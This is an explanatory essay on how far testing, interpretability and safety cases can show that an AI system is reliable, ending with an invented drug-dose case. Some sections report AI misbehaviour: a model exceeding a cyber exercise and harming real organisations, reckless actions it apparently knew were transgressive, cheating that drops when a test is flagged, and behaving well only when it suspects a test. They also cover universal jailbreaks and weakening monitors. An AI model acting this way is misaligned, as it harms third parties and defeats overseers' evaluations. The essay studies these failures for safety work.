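Software testers have long relied on a similar assumption in equivalence partitioning. They divide a program's possible inputs into classes that the program should treat the same way, then try one or a few inputs from each. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) examines how much such tests prove.

A class of inputs is homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. If every class were homogeneous, passing one test from each would prove the program correct. But the tester can't know that the classes are homogeneous without already knowing where the program fails. A class that the tester only guesses to be homogeneous may mix successes and failures, so one pass is weak evidence about the rest of the class.

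Hamlet and Taylor also compared partition testing with the same number of purely random tests. In one set of simulations, a few classes of inputs nearly always failed and many rarely did. Random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure in every case they tried. Making the classes more homogeneous helped partition testing only slightly. Partition testing had a clear advantage when it directed more tests to inputs that were likely to cause failures.

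So a good partition can help find faults, but passing its tests doesn't give much assurance. Passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. For 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a system must pass about 4.6 million tests on inputs typical of actual use.

Researchers could improve on the tester's guesses by using interpretability to look for evidence that a model handles a group of inputs with the same mechanism. But the number of regions they find may depend on how they measure similarity. Sun's 64 groups of addition problems formed five families at one threshold and a single family at a lower one. If each family needs 2,995 tests, the total is about 15,000 tests at the first threshold and about 3,000 at the lower one.

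Heuristics also overlap, so the inputs that fit one rule don't form a separate region. Hamlet and Taylor discuss the same difficulty in tests that aim to run every line of a program, where one input runs many lines. Testers can get separate regions by treating each combination of rules as its own region, but twenty rules that each either apply or don't could create up to 2²⁰ of them, about a million. Tests that cover every rule could easily miss a combination in which the rules' votes add up to the wrong answer.

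### Failures of a kind not yet seen

A tester who can't list the regions can still estimate how much remains undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next input will produce a new kind of failure. The bound excludes kinds that have already appeared, since the developer can fix or plan for them.

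Estimating the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure is like estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The Good-Turing method estimates this chance as the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once. If six of 3,000 tests each revealed a kind of failure that never recurred, the estimated chance that the next test will reveal another new kind is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. A patchwork with many rare gaps should keep producing one-off failures, while a single systematic fault should repeatedly cause the same kind of failure.

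Developers usually check results as they go and stop when they are satisfied, which can invalidate a bound calculated for a fixed number of tests. Li and colleagues propose a method whose bound remains valid no matter when the developer stops. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, it also gave tighter bounds than simple versions of the Good-Turing approach.

The method can be extended to cases where the test mix differs from the deployment mix in a known way. But no correction can make up for having too few tests in a region. In the earlier example, the rare region makes up 0.1% of the tests and 20% of the deployment inputs, so each of its three tests would have to count as about 200 tests.

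### Fewer tests for a narrower question

A tester may need very few tests to rule out one particular mechanism. For example, suppose a model looks only one column ahead for carries and guesses when the carry is unclear. It would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the hundreds digit right on ten unclear sums in a row. Such a model is right on 95% of random sums, so a tester using random sums would need about 135 correct answers in a row to make the mechanism equally implausible.

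Kaur makes the same point about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a harmful response, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. If the procedure succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence of safety.

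Choosing inputs this way saves tests but doesn't bound the overall failure rate, because the model could have another fault that those inputs don't trigger. Hamlet and Taylor warn against treating fault-finding tests as evidence of everyday reliability, because such tests don't resemble everyday use.

### Failures too rare to test for

Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high for a system that runs often. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 2,000 answers is wrong is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

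*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of arithmetic to aircraft software. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the software should run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

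Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from another direction. They asked what an observer with no prior beliefs should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million.

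Someone who wants more confidence than this needs evidence from elsewhere. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the tester can test it for only 1,000. The tester then essentially has to believe that the system meets the requirement before the test begins. Knowledge of a mechanism could in principle justify such a belief, but Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates are often wrong.

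Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that faster computers have made far longer test runs feasible since 1993, and that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Longer runs make other doubts more important, such as whether the program marking the answers is accurate. A program that misses one failure in ten would leave some failures undetected however many tests it marked.

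They also distinguish evidence that a system fails rarely from evidence that it has no faults. A finding that a network runs a correct algorithm is mostly the second kind of evidence. If the finding is true and complete, the failure rate within the algorithm's scope is zero, but if it is wrong, it provides no estimate of the failure rate.

### Reading the weights instead of sampling inputs

Some faults are so rare that random tests would practically never find them, even though they are clear from the network's weights. Czumaj and Sohler (2025) prove this in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* for a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The tester checks whether the network outputs 0 on every input.

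In their example, one group of inputs pushes the output towards 1 and a second group, twice as large, pushes it towards 0. The network outputs 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many 1s as the second. If the groups have 100 and 200 inputs, a random test sets about 50 of the first group and 100 of the second to 1, so the output is almost always 0. Czumaj and Sohler's formula puts the chance of a 1 below 4 in a million for these groups, and below 2 in 100 billion for groups of 200 and 400. The number of random tests needed to find a deviation therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network.

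Their alternative picks a random sample of inputs and hidden neurons, reads the weights that connect them, and scales up the result. It then checks whether any setting of the sampled inputs would push the output clearly above zero. The number of weights it reads depends on the required accuracy but not on the size of the network, so it runs in constant time.

This constant is so large that, with the published algorithm's sample sizes and a 5% chance of error, the example needs more than 10¹⁶ sampled inputs, far more than any real network has. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to make these numbers small. Their result shows that reading weights can have an exponential advantage in principle, but it doesn't provide a usable test.

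The guarantee is also approximate. The method can tell a network that always outputs 0 from one that would output 0 almost everywhere only if a substantial share of its weights were changed. It might accept a network with a fault that changing a few weights would fix. Deciding exactly whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Czumaj and Sohler extend the method to networks with several layers and outputs, but only for functions that give the same output on nearly every input. Transformers, and tasks such as addition, are outside its reach. (Compact proofs can handle richer tasks, though so far only in small networks.)

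The advantage also depends on knowing the distribution of inputs. Czumaj and Sohler measure how often a network deviates on uniformly random inputs. They prove that if the distribution is unknown and the tester can only sample from it, no method can work with a constant number of queries, even to check whether the output is always 0.

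## Weighing the mechanism in a safety case

A low bound on a failure rate justifies using a system only if the bound is low enough for the intended use and the tests resemble that use. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries argue these points in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and a claim about a model's mechanism can support or weaken one.

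### How a safety case is built

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, name four components of a safety case. The objectives define "safe enough". The scope sets the conditions the case covers, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives, and it includes the developer's confidence in each claim. The evidence supports the claims. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

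Buhl and colleagues give the example of a model that anyone can use through a free account. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried. The scope allows for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training, after which the developer has to write a new case.

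*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument, one of which is inability, meaning that the model cannot do harm. A developer can also argue that its control measures are strong enough, that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for the model.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases with long-standing practice in other industries and find that they fall short. In one AI template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. An aircraft, they point out, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash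 in tests. Safety engineers call a case written only to confirm a decision "paper safety".

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine pathways to catastrophic harm in 60 pages.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its argument about misalignment on eight claims. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The four claims beneath it cover experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, these models' own training, and the alignment tests. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires the four to be at least partly independent. Anthropic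 also lists its doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### The step that a mechanism can support

Suppose the evidence is 3,000 tests without a failure and the claim is that the model works on every input in its scope. The argument linking the two has to include a reason to expect the same result on untested inputs. One possible reason is that the model handles all inputs with the same procedure, and claims about mechanism usually enter a safety case at this step.

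Researchers have to recover a network's procedure from the finished model because nobody chose it, whereas aircraft engineers chose their mechanism and can produce the drawings. The researchers' description therefore needs a small safety case of its own. That case should give evidence that the procedure is correct, that it covers the whole scope, and that no other part of the network overrules it. The chess network that finds a winning move and then discards it would fail the last requirement.

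A safety case doesn't always need to explain the model's mechanism. If inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the tests and nobody is choosing them to cause failures, the test results are enough, and a heuristic ensemble with a low failure rate is as acceptable as an algorithm. A reviewer can check whether a safety case depends on the mechanism by crossing out every sentence about the model's internals and seeing which conclusions still follow.

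### When a capability has to be reliable

For a capability that people want to rely on, a general algorithm is generally better than a patchwork of heuristics, because test results carry over more easily to a new mix of inputs. But the algorithm's description has to include its faults and limits, since a single procedure can still be wrong. Column addition without carrying, for example, fails on sums that require a carry.

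Knowing which inputs trigger a fault can help a safety case, because the developer can keep those inputs away from the model. In two-number sums, for example, Mistral-7B mostly got the hundreds digit wrong when the tens digits added up to 9. A few lines of ordinary code could detect those sums in advance and send them to a calculator. Llama3-8B's errors seem to come from many weak contributions, and a developer can't build such a filter for them unless someone finds a pattern in the errors.

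### When a dangerous capability has to be absent

A patchwork is more worrying when a safety case claims that a model can't do something. Tests of harmful tasks usually report an average success rate, which can be low for a patchy capability even if it works well on some inputs. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one success. Suppose a request succeeds 2% of the time, attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a success. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

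So a test for a dangerous capability should report the best results as well as the average, and testers should search for favourable inputs the way Mondorf and colleagues searched for unfavourable ones.

A general mechanism causes a different problem, since it may transfer to uses that nobody tested. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to work out months and plain sums. A model could likewise learn to plan experiments from harmless chemistry, apply the same procedure to dangerous chemistry, and fail only because it lacks certain facts, much like the small networks that chain facts. A little extra training could then supply the dangerous capability all at once, and the safety case would have allowed too small a margin for improvement.

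This makes it hard to interpret the biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on research problems. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation is.

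If one weak procedure for judging ideas causes all these failures, a single improvement could remove them all. If they come from many separate gaps, progress should be more gradual, but an expert may already work around some of them. The exercise doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this method would provide warning before someone overcomes the models' weaknesses.

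### When a disposition has to hold everywhere

A safety case often requires a model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly on every input. Training can cover only some inputs, and several rules will fit those, some much narrower than others.

Research on emergent misalignment has studied this choice in a setting where generalising is harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow field begins to behave badly in others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three such models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training field eight times, and 27%, 35% and 27% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned.

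In principle, a narrow rule such as "give bad answers about medicine" would have fitted the medical training data just as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one fine-tuning task towards such a solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that behaved better in general while fitting the training data equally well. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily arrive at narrow solutions, though they may still exist.

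Good dispositions may spread in the same way to some extent. But even the bad disposition was far from universal, since about two-thirds or more of the answers outside the training field were still acceptable in all three models. The degree of misalignment also varied between prompts, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict it after fine-tuning from the original model's internal activity on each prompt. A developer could use such predictions to decide which prompts to test most heavily.

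The claim that a model will always refuse harmful requests has so far been false. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. KataGo's defences likewise made attacks harder without ruling them out.

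A model's statements about its own disposition are weak evidence too. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with a live internet connection and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

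The mechanism that produces the model's answers to questions about harm evidently doesn't determine what the model does during a task. A safety case that relied on those answers would be using tests of one mechanism as evidence about another.

The August risk report makes separate claims about pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Ordinary tests should fairly quickly find a bad disposition that affects all of a model's behavior. They could miss one that appears only in certain contexts, and Anthropic lists the possibility of such hidden misalignment among its doubts.

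Generality doesn't make a disposition safe either. A network that followed the rule "behave well if this looks like a test, and otherwise do whatever gets the task done" would pass every test that looked like a test. It would also be running an algorithm by this report's definition, because the rule is short and applies to every input.

### When a monitor has to work

Many developers use a second model or a probe to watch for bad behaviour. The same question applies to the monitor's own mechanism. It might detect something that all instances of a harmful act have in common, or it might react to words and patterns that happened to accompany the act in its training examples.

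Huang and colleagues' right-or-wrong probe did far worse once the currency symbol changed, so it had learned a heuristic that depended on the symbol. In a safety case, its high score on dollar prices would support only the claim that it works on dollar prices. To support a wider claim about a monitor, a developer has to test it on kinds of misbehaviour that were kept out of its training, and real examples are often scarce.

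UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't understand their limits well. The techniques can also become less effective as the models they monitor change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. A safety case for a monitor therefore has to name the versions of both the monitor and the model it watches.

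### Can interpretability give high reliability?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the hopeful case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that people now learn of a jailbreak only by finding it, but that if they could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He also thinks opacity keeps AI out of safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set the limits on a model's behaviour.

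Anthropic had already published an attempt at such an argument. Roger Grosse's *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* (2024) covers models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, one on control measures, and one on an analysis of what the training rewards. Grosse does not call any of them fully successful against the risk of sabotage, and they were never company policy.

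Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the way to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he now argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He tentatively defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

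Nanda's reasons mostly concern the limits of the methods. The tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Showing that something is absent is harder still, since a researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it. He thinks people who distrust behavioural tests, with good reason, have held internal ones to a lower standard.

He still wants both behavioural tests and internal checks, because their errors may differ. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and internal checks miss half. If the misses are independent, a dangerous model gets past both only 5% of the time. If the internal checks always fail on the models that the tests miss, the figure stays at 10%. So a safety case that counts internal evidence as a separate layer should also argue that the internal checks fail in different circumstances from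 the behavioural tests.

One reply to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed a way to avoid having to prove that nothing is hidden in a model. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another commenter answered that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it set out to explain. A further reply raised a worry that would remain even at 99.9%, which is that the understood part might be a long tail of heuristics that make sense individually but do something unexpected together.

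That last worry applies specifically to patchworks. A person can check all of a short algorithm, and an understanding of 99.9% might be nearly complete. But a reviewer could approve each of a million heuristics and still not know how their contributions add up on a new input, as with Llama3-8B's arithmetic.

Among the other commenters, one argued that developers only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which doesn't require a full account of the model. Another suspected that the internals of commercial models could be less misleading than their outputs, because companies work so hard to make the outputs sound friendly. A third compared the field with neuroscience and doubted that easier access to the neurons would remove the field's basic difficulties. This commenter mainly feared that people would trust the methods too much when making decisions.

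The evidence in the earlier sections supports Nanda's view on high reliability. The best descriptions of language models leave some of the performance unexplained, and a gap of a few per cent is many times the 0.1% that a 99.9% target allows. But many decisions need much less than 99.9%. By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had stopped aiming for complete understanding and turned to methods it could check against concrete tasks on current models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

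### What developers now take from internals

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model and its tests, has a separate section on "white-box" analyses, which look at internal activity. *White-Box Interpretability* explains that the company used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into simpler features. Some of these features related to strategic manipulation or avoiding suspicion. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the researchers also suppressed the internal signs that the model had noticed a test, to see whether its behaviour changed.

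In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. This counts against the explanation that the model hadn't recognised what it was doing.

These findings all concern particular states in particular conversations. They help to find problems and to explain them afterwards, but none identifies a procedure that a model applies to every input, so they don't support conclusions about untested inputs. As its September card records, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

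Test awareness threatens that step. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of AISI's misalignment test runs. If 1,000 runs with the same share showed no failures, they would put the failure rate below 0.3%. But the model would have considered whether it was being evaluated in 960 of them, and the other 40 alone would put the failure rate only below about 7%. If the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test, the 7% bound is the relevant one. Even that bound is optimistic, because the 40 runs aren't a random sample of ordinary use.

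A model can consider whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured how often internal signs of test awareness were connected to a substantive choice. They were in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

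In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put the publicly available version of the same model in an environment that invites cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up more widely, honest behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of the disposition that a safety case needs.

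### An invented case: checking drug doses

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital wants a language model to check prescriptions after a pharmacist has checked them. The model reads the drug, dose, frequency and patient's weight, and answers "within the limit" or "above the limit" in a single pass.

The safety case covers one version of the model, used on typed prescriptions in English for 40 listed drugs, with doses in milligrams and patients weighing 3 to 120 kg. The objective is for the model to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 overdoses.

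For one of the drugs the daily limit is 60 mg per kilogram. The model might calculate, multiplying the dose by the number of doses a day, multiplying 60 by the weight, and comparing the two. Or it might combine heuristics about what prescriptions for this drug usually look like. These are the answers each mechanism would give:

| Prescription | Daily total and limit | Calculation | Usual-dose heuristics |
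|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mg four times a day, 18 kg | 1,000 mg, limit 1,080 mg | Within | Within |
| 250 mg four times a day, 12 kg | 1,000 mg, limit 720 mg | Above | Within |
| 265 mg four times a day, 18 kg | 1,060 mg, limit 1,080 mg | Within | Above |

A third possibility is a mixture, in which the model calculates for common drugs and goes by appearances for rare ones.

The hospital first tests 4,000 overdoses that match its usual mix of prescriptions, and the model catches them all. That puts the miss rate below 0.08% for this mix, whatever the mechanism. The testers then use the ten most common drugs to try 400 overdoses like the one in the table's second row, which look normal but are too much for the patient. The model catches all of these too. If it missed 1% of such cases, it would have had a 2% chance of catching all 400, so it is very unlikely to be relying on usual-dose heuristics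 for those ten drugs.

Next, researchers look for where the model represents the patient's limit. They copy the activity that seems to carry that limit from one prescription's run into another's, using pairs where the swap should change the answer. The answer changes as predicted in 97% of swaps for 36 of the drugs, but in only 55% for four rarely used drugs, as we would expect from the mixture.

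Even for the 36 drugs, the model has to retrieve each drug's limit before it can calculate, and a sound calculation with a wrong limit gives a wrong answer. The limits form a lookup table, so the testers check every entry with one prescription just below the limit and one just above it.

Some doubt remains because nobody has explained the 3% of swaps that failed, and a different description might fit the successful ones equally well. Another part of the model could also override the calculation in rare cases. The researchers used tidy prescriptions, and an odd string of characters in a messy one might disrupt how the model reads it, much as "@@" disrupted Claude's count of characters.

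The hospital therefore uses the model only for the 36 drugs, and pharmacists keep doing their own check. Any change to the model, including fine-tuning, means repeating the tests and the swaps.

The model will give an answer to almost anything, so inputs outside the scope need separate handling. An ordinary program checks that the drug is on the list, the weight is in range and the unit is milligrams, and sends everything else to a second pharmacist. It also sends any prescription that contains a free-text note, since a note might mention a kidney problem that changes the limit. The hospital could also refer prescriptions on which the internal signs of the calculation are weak. It shouldn't approve a prescription because the signs are strong, since internals have predicted failure better than success.

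### If the mechanism evidence is withdrawn

Suppose the swap results are unsound, perhaps because the mapping used to find the limits was too flexible. The hospital also wants to use the model at a specialist clinic, where six of the 36 drugs account for 30% of overdoses. Those six made up only 2% of the original tests, or 80 overdoses.

| Part of the conclusion | With the mechanism evidence | Without it |
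|---|---|---|
| 36 drugs, usual mix | Miss rate below 0.08% | The same |
| Specialist clinic | Below 0.08%, if the model uses one procedure for all 36 drugs | Could be as high as 1.2% |
| Four rare drugs | Excluded | 20 clean tests, so a miss rate of up to 14% |

The conclusion about the main hospital doesn't depend on the mechanism at all. The 400 misleading overdoses also still count, because they tested behaviour.

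The safety case for the clinic loses all its support. Eighty tests without a miss show only that the miss rate for the six drugs is below 3.7%. Those drugs account for 30% of the clinic's overdoses, so they alone could bring its overall miss rate to 1.1%, about ten times the 0.1% target. Even with the swap results, if each bound is treated as the true rate, the clinic's expected miss rate stays below the target only if the reviewer is about 98% confident that the model uses one procedure for all 36 drugs. Few findings about language models justify that much confidence. About 3,000 tests without a miss, on overdoses from the clinic's own mix, would show that the model meets the target without any claim about mechanism.

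The exclusion of the four rare drugs should stay. The swap results gave the first reason to suspect them, but 20 tests were never enough to approve them, and a second pharmacist can check those few prescriptions with little extra work. If a finding about mechanism turns out to be unsupported, a cautious reviewer withdraws the permissions that depended on it and keeps the restrictions until other evidence shows they are unnecessary.

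The hospital could also avoid most of the problem by changing the design. The model would only copy the drug, dose, frequency and weight into a form, and an ordinary program would do the multiplication and compare the result with a checked list of limits. The safety case would then only have to show that the model copies those four items correctly, which a pharmacist can verify at a glance.
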